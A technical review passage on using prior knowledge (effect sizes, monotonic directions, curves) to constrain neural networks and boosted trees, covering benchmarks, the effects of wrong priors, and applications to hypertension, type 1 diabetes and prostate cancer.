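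Claes and colleagues studied this problem directly with partial dependence steering. They compared a penalty at the observed values of an input with a penalty on an evenly spaced grid over its full range. They also compared two levels of knowledge: the exact curve, or just its formula with the numbers left to be learned. One of their artificial tasks was the Friedman problem, a standard test function with ten independent inputs, five of which have no effect:

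$$y=10\sin(\pi x_0x_1)+20(x_2-0.5)^2+10x_3+5x_4+\text{noise}$$

They trained on 300, 150 or 50 examples, with validation sets of the same size, and repeated the training from 10 random starting points. The noise variance was always 1, so the experiment tests the effect of scarce data but not of increasing noise.

The benefit depended on how hard the effect was to learn. A prior on the joint effect of $x_0$ and $x_1$ reduced the error at every sample size. A prior on the parabola in $x_2$ also helped. With 50 examples, the unconstrained network's average response to $x_2$ was a straight line instead of a parabola. A prior on the linear effects of $x_3$ and $x_4$ made hardly any difference, because the unconstrained network had already learned them well from 50 examples. SEANN's priors are all linear too (on the log scale for ratios), so Claes and colleagues' result suggests that a network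 may gain little from them when its inputs are accurately measured and unrelated.

The second artificial task multiplies two effects:

$$y=15x_0^3\cos(\pi x_0)\cdot\frac{(x_1-1)^2}{2}+\text{noise}$$

Here the inputs are correlated, and the prior concerns $x_0$. With 50 examples, networks with a penalty at the observed values were about as accurate as unconstrained networks trained on 300, and networks with the penalty on a grid were much more accurate still. In a separate experiment on a damped pendulum, networks given the exact curve on a grid needed 25 recorded swings to match unconstrained networks trained on 50.

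To test predictions outside the training range, Claes and colleagues removed all training and validation examples with $x_0$ below −1.25 or above 1.25. With 150 or 300 examples, the unconstrained networks did as well as the constrained ones inside this range, and sometimes better. Outside it, the grid greatly reduced the error. The penalty at the observed values helped only slightly or made predictions worse, even when they supplied the exact curve.

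The concrete dataset contains 1,030 samples aged 1 to 365 days, and the prior is that strength rises with the logarithm of age. Claes and colleagues trained on 25, 50 or 100 samples no older than 15 days and tested on 706 older ones. The logarithm rises by 3.2 from day 15 to day 365, but if a network continued in a straight line at the logarithm's day-15 slope, its curve would rise by 23.3, about seven times as much. A penalty applied only at the observed ages cannot prevent this, because those ages also stop at day 15. Applying the penalty on a grid of ages up to day 365 keeps the average response close to a logarithm over the whole range.

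Over 20 random splits of the data, the grid reduced the error on older concrete to close to that of networks trained on all ages. Networks with a penalty at the observed ages did better than unconstrained ones with 100 samples but worse at the smaller sample sizes.

The last dataset covers more than a million lakes, rivers and other inland waters. The network predicts pH, and the prior is that pH rises with the logarithm of alkalinity, the water's capacity to neutralise acid. Training used only sites with alkalinity below 250 microequivalents per litre, though typical values go up to 8,000. Applying the penalty on a grid again worked far better than the alternatives, and applying it at the observed values gave the worst models. However, the dataset's pH and alkalinity values are estimates, so the estimation method may have contributed to the smooth relation between them.

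Within the training range, the prior's advantage usually shrank with more data. For concrete of all ages, it had disappeared by 100 samples. Outside the range, the grid kept its advantage at every sample size, because the added examples did not extend the range.

The grid penalty still needs a good curve, and researchers can get a formula's numbers wrong when they estimate them from a narrow range of data. Claes and colleagues removed the Friedman examples with $x_2$ above 0.75 and trained on 50 of the rest. Only the grid penalty came reasonably close to recovering the parabola, and only when they supplied the parabola's exact numbers.

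The tests also compared the method with hybrid models, which add the known formula to a network that learns whatever the formula misses. Hybrids had the lowest errors on the Friedman problem, where the effects are additive. On the task with multiplied effects, they were only slightly better than unconstrained networks. For older concrete, a hybrid called APHYNITY did about as badly as an unconstrained network, although it contained the logarithm. Its network part was free to do anything beyond day 15, including cancelling the formula.

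A simpler use of the same knowledge would be to give the network the logarithm of age as an input. The largest age in the data is 24 times the largest training age, but its logarithm is only about twice as large, so the network would have to extrapolate much less far. Comparing against this baseline would show how much of the gain requires a penalty.

### DIM on artificial and travel data

Salim and colleagues tested DIM on the 5,000 artificial cases with bumpy rising curves and on ride-hailing trips in Chicago. For Chicago, the networks predict the number of trips for each of 67,498 pairs of origins and destinations. The priors are that trips increase with the number of commuters and with job density at either end, and that there are more trips when both ends are downtown. The researchers tried each prior separately in four types of network with five penalty weights.

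For each combination of prior and network, the paper highlights the weight with the lowest mean squared error on the test data. At these weights, DIM improved all 12 combinations on the artificial data, by 3% to 20%, and 19 of the 20 combinations on the Chicago data, by 1% to 36%. The exception is a network with three hidden layers and a prior on commuters travelling from work to home, although the paper's text says that every combination improved.

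Choosing the best of five results on the test data makes almost any method look good. The appendix gives the results for every weight. In 44 of the 100 Chicago runs with a penalty, the error was higher than without one.

| Network | Error without the penalty | Penalised runs with a higher error |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 14.4 | 16 of 25 |
| Three hidden layers | 17.1 | 20 of 25 |
| Five hidden layers | 23.7 | 7 of 25 |
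| Convolutional | 38.8 | 1 of 25 |

The penalty mostly helped the networks that had high errors without it. It may correct poor models, but each type of network had only one run without a penalty, so one unlucky run would produce the same pattern. In the network with one hidden layer, the 25 penalised runs had an average error of 15.9 and a standard deviation of 17% of that average. If the penalty's weight made no difference, the best of five runs would still have an error about 20% below the average by chance.

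Results also differ between other measures of error. For the convolutional network, the best penalty weight reduced the mean squared error by 11% to 24% but increased the mean absolute error by 2% to 8%. Salim and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces large errors without improving the typical prediction.

The artificial data give somewhat better support, since the error fell in 47 of the 60 penalised runs. But the gain may not come from learning the right effect. The rising curve for one input, $x_2$, adds a variance of only about 4 to the outcome (leaving out the random bumps), while the noise has a variance of 100. A prior on $x_2$ still reduced one network's error by 18%, which is more likely due to less overfitting in general, or to chance, than to a better estimate of so small an effect.

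### Monotone networks on their shared benchmark

Researchers who design networks with guaranteed monotonic effects usually test them on the same few datasets. In 2026, Krasnov and colleagues compiled the results of many such designs and added their own monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network. The table compares their network with the best other monotone network on each task.

| Task | Examples | Inputs with a prior | Kolmogorov-Arnold network | Best other monotone network |
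|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), accuracy | 6,172 | 4 of 13 | 69.6% | 69.5% |
| Loan default, accuracy | 0.5 million | 5 of 28 | 65.49% | 65.47% |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 5,606 | 2 of 130 | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Heart disease, accuracy | 303 | 2 of 13 | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| Blog feedback, root mean squared error | 54,000 | 8 of 276 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Car mileage (AutoMPG), mean squared error | 398 | 3 of 8 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

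The leading designs perform almost equally well, and the datasets are too small to show which is best. If a fifth of the heart patients are in the test set, one patient changes the score by 1.6 percentage points, about the whole difference in that row. On AutoMPG, the Kolmogorov-Arnold network's error varied by 4.2 around its average of 6.7.

These comparisons include no unconstrained neural network, so they show which monotone design is most accurate but not whether monotonicity helps. Krasnov and colleagues included an unconstrained Kolmogorov-Arnold network when they tested their monotone version on artificial increasing functions. With two inputs, the unconstrained network's error was 0.02 and the monotone version's was 0.01. With six inputs, the errors were 16,063 and 0.05. The true values in this test lie between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The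 constraint evidently prevented a breakdown in this kind of network, but an unconstrained network that fails so badly is a poor baseline for measuring the value of a prior.

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* by correcting the predictions of an ordinary network after training. Suppose the network predicts a price of 300,000 for a house with three rooms and 280,000 for the same house with four. Their method can raise the second prediction to 300,000, the highest value predicted for any smaller number of rooms. The corrected model never predicts a lower price for the same house with more rooms, and any change in accuracy comes from the correction alone.

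The correction barely changed accuracy. The mean squared error on AutoMPG was 9.33 before the correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after it, depending on which inputs had a prior, with a standard deviation of about 3 across repeated splits. Accuracy stayed at 85% for heart disease and 84% for income. Yet the original networks often violated the priors. For up to half of the AutoMPG cases, and up to 98% of cases in another dataset, changing a constrained input could move the prediction the wrong way. This fits Kriuk's argument that how often a network violates a prior does not determine how much accuracy it loses when the prior is enforced.

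The gap between the unconstrained error of 9.33 on AutoMPG and the 6.2 to 7.6 of the best recent monotone networks may not be due to the constraint, because the networks also differ in design, tuning and test splits. Such choices can matter more than monotonicity. On the blog task, Nolte and colleagues reduced their network's error from 0.160 to 0.155 by keeping only a few important inputs. A similarly reduced version of the smooth min-max network had an error of 0.154, compared with 0.192 for the full version, although both versions were monotone.

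## Experiments with wrong priors, and ways to catch them

### How sound science becomes a wrong constraint

A published effect can be correct for the people and question studied but still be wrong as a constraint on a network. The mercury and fish example, where the true direct effects are 1 for mercury and −2 for fish, shows how.

Suppose the two inputs are correlated only because each unit of fish brings 0.8 units of mercury. A study of people who eat more fish then measures a total effect of $-2+0.8=-1.2$. This number already includes the harm from the mercury in the fish, so if a researcher imposes it as the direct effect of fish in a network that also receives mercury, the best-fitting slope for mercury drops from 1 to 0.36.

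Pooled estimates cause similar trouble when the original studies adjusted for different variables. Studies of mercury that ignored diet would report a slope of −0.6. Imposing that slope on a network that receives fish intake makes mercury look protective and shrinks the estimated benefit of fish.

Measurement error in old studies can also damage a model trained on good data. If earlier researchers adjusted for mercury but recorded fish intake with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.75, they would have found a fish slope of −0.78. Imposing that slope on accurate new data leaves mercury with a slope of 0.02.

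A prior can easily end up in the wrong units when data are standardised. The same error raises the standard deviation of recorded fish intake from 1 to 1.25, so the correct slope of −2 per original unit becomes −2.5 per standard deviation. A researcher who leaves the prior at −2 after standardising imposes a slope of only −1.6 per original unit. In one experiment, Guimbaud and colleagues added exactly this much error to fish intake, and they also standardised their data. If they standardised after adding the error and kept the prior at −2, the mismatch in units could explain about half of the error that remained in SEANN's mercury effect.

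| Mistake | Imposed slope | Other input's slope | Mean squared error, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of fish used as a direct effect | Fish −1.2 | Mercury 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Mercury slope from studies that ignored fish | Mercury −0.6 | Fish −0.72 | 0.92 |
| Fish slope flattened by old measurement error | Fish −0.78 | Mercury 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Fish slope in the wrong units | Fish −1.6 | Mercury 0.68 | 0.06 |

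A constraint can also be right for some people and wrong for others. Suppose risk equals the square of a person's distance from an ideal weight, which gives a U-shaped curve. If the population's average weight is one unit above the ideal, with a variance of 1, a straight line fitted to this curve has a slope of 2. But the true slope for someone one unit below the ideal is −2, so a constraint based on the fitted line has the wrong sign for people below the ideal weight.

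Population-average odds ratios understate the effect on individuals. In the earlier example of a population with risks of 0.1 and 0.9, the odds ratio was 1.5 for each person but 1.16 for the population as a whole. A network that applied 1.16 to each person would raise the average risk from 0.500 to 0.513 instead of 0.537.

Effects can also change between populations. The total effect of fish is −1.2 in a population where each unit of fish brings 0.8 units of mercury, but −1.8 in one where it brings 0.2.

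### Curves that were nearly right

Claes and colleagues tested partial dependence steering with two deliberately wrong curves. The first was for the Friedman problem, in which part of the outcome is $10\sin(\pi x_0x_1)$. They replaced this term with a sum of three sine and three cosine waves that repeat whenever $x_0x_1$ increases by 1. The true term repeats only when $x_0x_1$ increases by 2, so the sum cannot match it exactly.

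It can come close, though, because the product runs only from 0 to 1, and over that range the true curve is a single arch. The best such sum typically misses it by about 0.2 and never by more than about 0.9, while the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. Networks with this prior beat unconstrained ones at all three sample sizes, in both accuracy and average effect. With 50 examples, they even beat networks that were given the correct formula and had to learn its parameters. Claes and colleagues attribute this to the frequency of the waves, which networks given the correct formula had to estimate but the wrong formula fixes in advance. The wrong curve also helped when they removed the training examples with $x_0$ above 0.75, especially when they applied the penalty on a grid.

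In the second test, on concrete, the prior used the square root of age instead of its logarithm. An expert might choose this curve if they knew only that concrete keeps getting stronger at a slowing rate. For concrete of all ages, the networks with this prior were no longer more accurate than unconstrained ones, and their learned effect followed the wrong curve.

When the training samples were no older than 15 days and the test samples were older, the square-root penalty on a grid did almost as well as the logarithmic one and beat unconstrained networks at every sample size. The square root is much too high by the end of a year, but most of the older samples are only 28 days old, and at that age it is closer to the logarithm than a straight line is. If all three curves agree at day 3 and day 14, then by day 28 the logarithm has gained a further 45% of its rise between those days, the square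 root 77% and the straight line 127%. Applying the penalty only at the observed ages failed with both the square root and the logarithm, since the two are hard to tell apart in the first two weeks.

These priors were only mildly wrong. Both could take roughly the right shape, and the method learned their height and steepness from the data. Claes and colleagues limit their conclusion to priors that still reasonably approximate the truth.

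*Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) describes a test that added random mistakes to a model's prior knowledge, a set of landmarks that link regions of the inputs to typical outputs. Randomly shifting the outputs did the most harm, worsening performance by 19% on average at the largest shift, but the model still beat one trained on data alone in 11 of 12 conditions. Deleting each landmark with a probability of one half worsened performance by 14% on average, and the model still beat the data-only model in all four configurations. The shifts were independent and averaged zero, so they could partly cancel, unlike the errors in a literature where every study understates an effect.

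### Reversed directions

Few researchers have trained a neural network with a prior that has an effect's direction reversed or its slope badly wrong. Guimbaud and colleagues gave SEANN correct effects in every experiment in their journal article, and they limit their conclusion to that case. Kancheti and colleagues assume that an expert's prior is correct and leave checking it to future work.

The clearest test of reversed directions is Koklev's (2025) *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, which used boosted trees to predict loan defaults and bankruptcies in five public datasets. Koklev trained XGBoost models without constraints, with directions based on economic reasoning, and with every direction reversed. The table shows the percentage by which the c-statistic fell below that of the unconstrained model.

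| Dataset | Training examples | Sensible directions | Reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 2.3% | About 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

The average loss was 0.9% with sensible directions and 8.6% with reversed ones. A loss of 21.2% would lower a c-statistic from 0.86 to 0.68. The losses were greatest on the two largest datasets, which fits the theory that more data cannot override a hard constraint. The ablation gap limits each of these losses, but that limit can evidently be high when the constrained inputs contain most of the information.

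Koklev suggests comparing the constrained model with one whose constraints are reversed. If both lose about the same amount of accuracy, the chosen directions are worth rechecking. By this test, the Polish results are a concern, because the sensible directions reduced accuracy more than half as much as the reversed ones did. He had constrained 41 of the 64 inputs, many of them financial ratios, and he suspects that so many constraints reduce accuracy in that dataset whatever their direction. Koklev also advises leaving an input unconstrained if its direction is doubtful, such as age, whose effect is often U-shaped.

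### A cancer model that contradicted the textbook

In practice, researchers have to notice a conflict between data and prior without knowing which is right. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues found such a conflict in a British trial of early bladder cancer (*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, 2026). They predicted recurrence in 435 patients from 18 inputs. According to clinical guidelines, higher values of seven of these inputs, including tumour stage and age, should not lower the risk.

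For each patient, they moved one input to the next-worse value that occurred in the data, kept everything else fixed and checked whether the predicted risk fell. In the unconstrained XGBoost model, the predicted risk fell in 90% of cases for carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive form of the disease) and in 74% for tumour stage. Conventional checks did not reveal this. The c-statistic was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, and the unconstrained model was well calibrated after a routine adjustment. Plots of the size of the Shapley values also looked normal, although the direction of the values did show the reversal.

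Comparing the model with the raw data shows whether a conflict with the guidelines comes from the data or from the model. The cancer came back in 45% of patients with the lowest tumour stage, 28% at the next stage and 19% of those classed as having carcinoma in situ. This pattern conflicts with the guidelines, but the model had learned it correctly from the data. For the number of tumours, the raw data agreed with the guidelines, but the model still got the direction of the effect wrong in 20% of cases. That error looks like overfitting, which a directional prior can safely remove.

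Abbas and colleagues checked whether the first kind came from excluding patients with short follow-up, and found almost the same association in the full trial. They think treatment is the more likely cause, because patients with more advanced disease probably received more aggressive therapy, but they cannot fully separate the effects of treatment and severity with their data.

The constraints removed every violation, but the model did not learn the textbook effect. Stage dropped to 17th of the 18 inputs in importance and carcinoma in situ to last, so the constrained model mostly ignored them. Abbas and colleagues argue that ignoring an input is safer than reversing its effect if a clinic assigns treatment differently. The trial data could not test that argument. When they held out one group of hospitals at a time, the two models had the same c-statistic, 0.721, but all the hospitals had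 taken part in the same trial.

### Letting the data decide how far to trust a prior

One safeguard is to fix only the form of the prior and learn its numbers from the data. This protects against an effect of the wrong size, such as a slope in the wrong units, but flaws in the data also affect the learned numbers. On the task in which Claes and colleagues multiplied two effects, networks with learned numbers sometimes predicted better than networks with the true numbers, but their average effect was slightly less accurate. In the mercury example with noisy fish intake, choosing the fish slope by validation error would give −0.78, and the prior would then add nothing.

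Researchers can also estimate the directions from data. Kriuk did this for the four weather inputs in his wildfire study, using only the training part of each split so that the test data could not influence the choice. The estimates matched the textbook directions for all four inputs in only 9 of 15 training sets, although each set contained about 21,000 records. Estimated directions can therefore change from one sample to the next. A confounder can also make them consistently wrong.

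A second safeguard is to choose the penalty weight on validation data and include zero among the options. Claes and colleagues did not include zero, so their method could weaken a bad prior but never discard it. SEANN's confidence formula cannot discard one either.

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, turn this idea into a general method called Statsformer. Their priors come from a language model, which scores how relevant each input is likely to be and may simply be wrong. The method has four steps:

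1. Train several kinds of model, such as Lasso regression and boosted trees, with the scores at different strengths. Strength zero, which ignores the scores, is always included.
2. Divide the data into $K$ parts and predict each part with models trained on the others.
3. Find the weighted average of the models that predicts these held-out outcomes best, using weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
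4. Retrain the models on all the data and combine them with those weights.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error of the combination before the final retraining satisfies

$$\text{error}\le\text{error of the best weighted average}+C\sqrt{\frac{K\log(LK/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of candidate models, $n$ is the number of examples, and $C$ depends on the loss and the size of the predictions. Retraining adds another term, which is small if the models change little when given the remaining data. Because the candidates include models without a prior, a bad prior can do only limited damage, and quadrupling the data halves the limit in the formula.

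They tested this on eight datasets by inverting the scores, so that the least relevant inputs looked the most important. The method then did about as well as the same combination without any prior. With the original scores, the average reduction in classification error ranged from zero to 26%. The largest reduction was on a leukaemia dataset with 1,000 inputs and only 189 patients.

Statsformer's priors concern which inputs matter, not the direction or slope of their effects, and its models in these tests were not neural networks. The same averaging would work with a constrained and an unconstrained network, but the weights would depend only on how well each network predicts the held-out data.

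### Correct priors that fail validation

That criterion can reject a correct prior. Take the mercury data with an error of 0.75 in fish intake, and give a share $w$ of the weight to a model with a fixed fish slope and the rest to the unconstrained model. With plentiful validation data containing the same error, the mean squared error is

$$0.88+1.37\,w^2\ \text{ if the fixed slope is the correct }-2,\qquad 0.88+7.13\,w^2\ \text{ if it is }+2$$

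Both are lowest at $w=0$. The safeguard protects the predictions in both cases, but it discards the true effect as completely as the opposite effect, so poor validation accuracy alone does not show that a prior is wrong.

A larger dataset of the same kind would not settle the question, because two different worlds produce the same joint distribution of recorded mercury, recorded fish intake and risk when the inputs and errors are normally distributed. In the first, the prior of −2 for the slope of fish is correct, mercury has a slope of 1, and the records of fish intake contain random error. In the second, the prior is badly wrong. The slopes are −0.78 for fish and 0.02 for mercury, the records are exact, and the outcome contains noise with a variance of 0.88.

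Accurate measurements for a small group would tell them apart. The table shows how the two models would do in that group.

| Model | Error if the old records were noisy | Error if the old records were exact |
|---|---|---|
| Fish slope fixed at −2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Unconstrained | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The group doesn't have to be large. Even if the outcomes also contained noise with a standard deviation of 1, a regression on 100 accurate records would estimate the fish slope with a standard error of about 0.17, and the two candidate slopes differ by about seven times that.

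Where no accurate method exists, researchers can measure some people twice with the inaccurate one. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two readings has twice the variance of a single error, here 1.125. Halving this gives an error variance of 0.5625, which would flatten a true slope of −2 to −0.78. The noisy data show the same slope, so the apparent conflict is what researchers should expect if the prior is correct. If the two readings always agreed, measurement error could not explain the gap and the prior would be in doubt. With 50 people measured twice, the estimated error variance would typically be off by about 20%, which puts the expected slope between about −0.70 and −0.89.

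Repeated readings don't reveal an error that a person makes both times. Someone who always understates how much fish they eat gives two consistent answers, so the calculated error is too small and a correct prior can still look wrong. An independent measure, such as a blood test for nutrients from fish, helps more in that case.

Better measurements of the same inputs do not resolve a conflict caused by a missing variable. In the bladder cancer trial, measuring tumour stage more precisely would not show whether treatment caused the reversal. To find out, researchers would need patients at the same stage who received different treatments for reasons unrelated to their prognosis, as in a randomised comparison.

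## Applied studies in medicine and public health

Real medical records contain natural errors and gaps. Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on these records with and without a prior, and check whether its learned effects agree with published studies or doctors' expectations. Three teams have done this for high blood pressure, type 1 diabetes and prostate cancer.

### High blood pressure in Catalonia

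*An informed machine learning based environmental risk score for hypertension* (Guimbaud, Calabre et al., 2025) applied SEANN to data from 18,337 adults aged 40 to 65 in Catalonia. Two networks used 53 environmental factors, defined broadly to include smoking, diet and sedentary behaviour, to predict who had high blood pressure. In one network, SEANN's penalty imposed 11 pooled effect sizes from meta-analyses. Both networks had a c-statistic of about 0.7.

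The priors could have changed the learned effects substantially without changing the c-statistic, because a single habit has little influence on how a model ranks people. Suppose the other inputs give a c-statistic of 0.700, and a new input that is unrelated to them has an odds ratio of 1.1 per standard deviation. If the inputs are normally distributed, adding the new one with its correct effect raises the c-statistic by about 0.0015, and adding it with its effect reversed lowers the c-statistic by about 0.0045.

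*Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (2026) found something similar in NHANES, an American health survey. Adding exercise, alcohol, smoking and sleep to demographic, socioeconomic and body measurements barely improved the ranking in any of five kinds of model. The paper cautions that lifestyle may still matter for blood pressure, since an input can be associated with an outcome and still add little to a prediction. In Kriuk's terms, the ablation gap for these inputs is small, so accuracy is a poor test of whether a prior on them has the right direction.

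### Scoring a network against its own priors

Averaged over all variables, the distance between the learned effects and the published ones was one-sixth as large with the priors as without them. This distance is the Shapley score that Guimbaud and colleagues used in the SEANN simulations. There, they measured it from the true formula, but real data come with no such formula, so here it was measured from the published effects.

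For the 11 variables with priors, this test is circular, because the penalty pulls the network toward the same literature that the score uses as its standard. In the straight-line case with penalty weight $\lambda$, data slope $b_{\text{data}}$ and published slope $v$, the learned slope $b$ satisfies

$$|b-v|=\frac{|b_{\text{data}}-v|}{1+\lambda}$$

The penalty divides the distance between the learned and published slopes by $1+\lambda$, whether the published slope is right or wrong. Suppose the true slope is 1, the data show it correctly, and the published slope is −2. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 5$, the learned slope is −1.5. Its distance from the published slope falls sixfold, from 3 to 0.5, while its error grows from 0 to 2.5.

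The variables without priors are more informative, since no penalty acted on them directly. How much they contributed to the sixfold drop depends on how many of them had a published effect to compare with. Suppose all variables started equally far from the literature, the 11 with priors ended up matching it perfectly, and the others did not move. The average distance would then fall sixfold if it included only about two of the variables without priors. If it included all 42 variables without priors, it would fall by only about a fifth, so a sixfold drop would mean that most of them had moved closer too.

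Guimbaud and colleagues report that the directions of these other associations became more consistent with earlier studies. This fits their simulation in which a correct prior about fish improved the estimated effect of mercury. But agreement on direction is a weak test, because in the mercury example, doubling the fish slope made the mercury slope far too steep but left its sign correct.

Earlier studies can also have the same flaws as the new data. The outcome here was whether people already had high blood pressure, and a diagnosis can change habits. If patients cut down on coffee after being diagnosed, coffee will look protective in this cohort and in any other that records habits and blood pressure at the same time.

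A stricter test would withhold each of the 11 published effects in turn, train the network with the other ten, and check whether its estimate of the withheld effect came closer to the published value. This would remove the direct circularity, but it would still measure agreement with the literature. Testing whether the effects are true would require evidence with different weaknesses, such as randomised trials that the meta-analyses did not include.

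### When insulin seems to raise blood glucose

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to lower their blood glucose, often when it is high or rising. Insulin therefore tends to precede high readings in their records, and a network can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. This error matters if doctors want to use the network as a "digital twin", a simulated patient on whom they can test doses.

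Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained a separate network for each of 13 patients from Manchester and 12 from an American dataset, OhioT1DM. They settled their method on the Manchester data before applying it to OhioT1DM, and trained every network from five random starts. Each network reads six hours of data and predicts glucose five minutes ahead. The inputs include estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body.

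The priors are that more insulin never raises the prediction and more carbohydrate never lowers it. For each example $x$, the method makes one copy with 50% more active insulin throughout the six hours and another with 50% more active carbohydrate. The prior loss is the average of

$$\max\bigl(0,\ f(x_{\text{more insulin}})-f(x)\bigr)+\max\bigl(0,\ f(x)-f(x_{\text{more carbohydrate}})\bigr)$$

and its weight is 0.1.

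The 50% increase has to apply to the original units. Suppose active insulin has a mean of 2 units and a standard deviation of 2. A value of 1 unit then standardises to −0.5. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives −0.75, which corresponds to half a unit, so the copy would have less insulin instead of more. Ibrahim and colleagues add a correction that prevents this.

They also trained some of their networks with masking, which hid about 60% of the glucose readings in 40% of the training batches. This was meant to make the networks rely more on treatment and less on recent glucose.

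Ibrahim and colleagues tested the learned effects by adding between 2 and 15 units of insulin and having each network forecast glucose two hours ahead, feeding each prediction back in as the next glucose reading. Each cell in the table lists Manchester first and Ohio second. Errors are root mean squared errors in mg/dL, and the last column gives the share of steps from one dose to the next that moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

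| Training | Error at 5 minutes | Error at 2 hours | Glucose change per unit of insulin | Wrong-way steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.6 / 5.9 | 64.2 / 67.9 | −2.0 / −0.5 | 29% / 26% |
| Penalty only | 6.9 / 6.3 | 75.0 / 88.1 | −7.1 / −7.3 | 5% / 0% |
| Masking only | 8.5 / 13.7 | 66.4 / 73.0 | +0.1 / +1.7 | 43% / 50% |
| Both | 8.2 / 13.2 | 69.3 / 72.5 | −5.2 / −3.4 | 8% / 5% |

The penalty made the response to insulin stronger and more consistent. With masking alone, the average response had the wrong sign for 6 of the 13 Manchester patients and 5 of the 12 Ohio patients. With the penalty added, it had the wrong sign for one Manchester patient and no Ohio patients. For carbohydrate, the share of steps in the wrong direction fell from about 30% to 4% in Manchester and 5% in Ohio. These figures may understate the errors, because Ibrahim and colleagues averaged ten forecasts per patient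 at each dose before counting, which can hide errors in single forecasts.

Ibrahim and colleagues say that the constraint makes five-minute forecasts less accurate as soon as it is switched on. Their results suggest that masking is responsible instead, because the constraint raised the five-minute error by only 0.3 to 0.4 mg/dL in unmasked networks and slightly lowered it in masked ones. At two hours, however, the constraint raised the error in the unmasked networks much more, by 11 mg/dL in Manchester and 20 mg/dL in Ohio.

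Repeating the last glucose reading gave better two-hour forecasts than any of these networks, with errors of 58.9 and 58.4. This rule ignores insulin, so it satisfies both priors perfectly but is useless for predicting the effect of a dose. This problem would not be apparent from its accuracy or the penalty.

The networks with both penalty and masking predicted a smaller drop in glucose after insulin than the Manchester patients' treatment settings imply. According to those settings, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 32 mg/dL on average. Under the study's assumption about how insulin decays, about half of that drop, roughly 16 mg/dL, should occur within two hours. The networks predicted about 5 mg/dL. Their predictions also did not clearly track the patients' individual sensitivity to insulin. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore describe their test as a preliminary screen for the direction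 of the response, not as proof that a network is safe to use.

### From five minutes to two hours

The penalty worked imperfectly in the two-hour test partly because it constrains a direct effect, while the test measures a total effect. During training, the penalty holds the glucose history fixed and compares predictions for the next five minutes. A two-hour forecast chains 24 predictions together, so extra insulin also changes the predicted glucose values that go back into the network.

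An exaggerated example shows how insulin's direct effect on a prediction can differ from its total effect. Suppose extra insulin directly lowers every prediction by 1 mg/dL, but the network has learned that glucose rebounds from low readings, perhaps because patients eat sugar when they feel unwell. If lowering a reading by 1 mg/dL raises the next prediction by 1.5, the extra insulin lowers the first prediction by 1 but raises the second by 0.5, and the penalty is still zero at both steps.

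The changes also differ in size. For a patient with half a unit of active insulin, the penalty tests an increase of a quarter of a unit, while the two-hour test adds up to 15 units.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a built-in constraint could carry over better, since it would hold at every step. But it would still govern only the direct effect. Guaranteeing the direction over two hours would also require that raising any past glucose reading never lower the network's predictions. That would prevent the network from extrapolating a trend, because if the latest reading is the same, a higher earlier reading means that glucose is falling.

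### What prostate cancer specialists noticed

For the prostate cancer study, Vallon and colleagues took their priors from a survey of five clinicians rather than from published effect sizes. They asked the clinicians how an increase in each input would affect ten-year survival if everything else stayed the same. They looked for inputs that most of the five agreed had an effect in a single direction, then settled the final list of nine with their main clinical collaborator. They chose a survey because searching the literature for every input would have taken longer, and because much of what clinicians know from experience is not written down.

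The constraints did not reduce accuracy, so Vallon and colleagues tested whether any constraints would have been equally harmless. They reversed all nine directions and trained 300 models at each sample size. The models with reversed directions were significantly less accurate at every size. The data therefore support the clinicians' directions as a group, but one wrong direction among the nine could still go unnoticed.

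The constrained and unconstrained models differed in their predictions, patient rankings and Shapley values. These differences shrank at first as the training sets grew, then levelled off without disappearing.

Vallon and colleagues then tested whether specialists would prefer the constrained model. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients. For each patient, they saw one chart per model showing the five inputs that had most influenced its prediction. They then picked the prediction they thought was better, without knowing how the models differed. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so they showed no overall preference. Their average confidence was also about the same whichever model they chose.

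The paper emphasises a different result, that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two explanations differed more. Each extra unit of Shapley distance multiplied the odds by about 1.34 ($p=0.031$). This is modest evidence from six people, particularly since the researchers deliberately picked pairs of models that differed a lot.

The charts may have been a poor way to show the difference, because a violation appears only when an input changes, and a chart for one patient shows a single value of each input. Curves of predicted survival against tumour stage would have shown the reversals. Even then, if clinicians preferred the constrained model, that would show only that it matched their expectations, and its constraints were based on those expectations.

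### Gaps in the records

In the prostate records, tumour stage was missing for 30% of patients, the overall stage group for 25% and the blood marker PSA for 9%. XGBoost doesn't need imputation because it learns which branch of a tree a record should follow when a value is missing. Vallon and colleagues varied the number of training patients but not the share of missing values, so their results don't show whether the constraints made up for the gaps.

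The masking in the diabetes study comes closest to such a test, although Ibrahim and colleagues did not intend it as one. Masking replaces readings with zero, which is the patient's average because the networks use standardised inputs. It therefore resembles mean imputation of values missing completely at random, followed by a test on complete records, as in SEANN's simulation.

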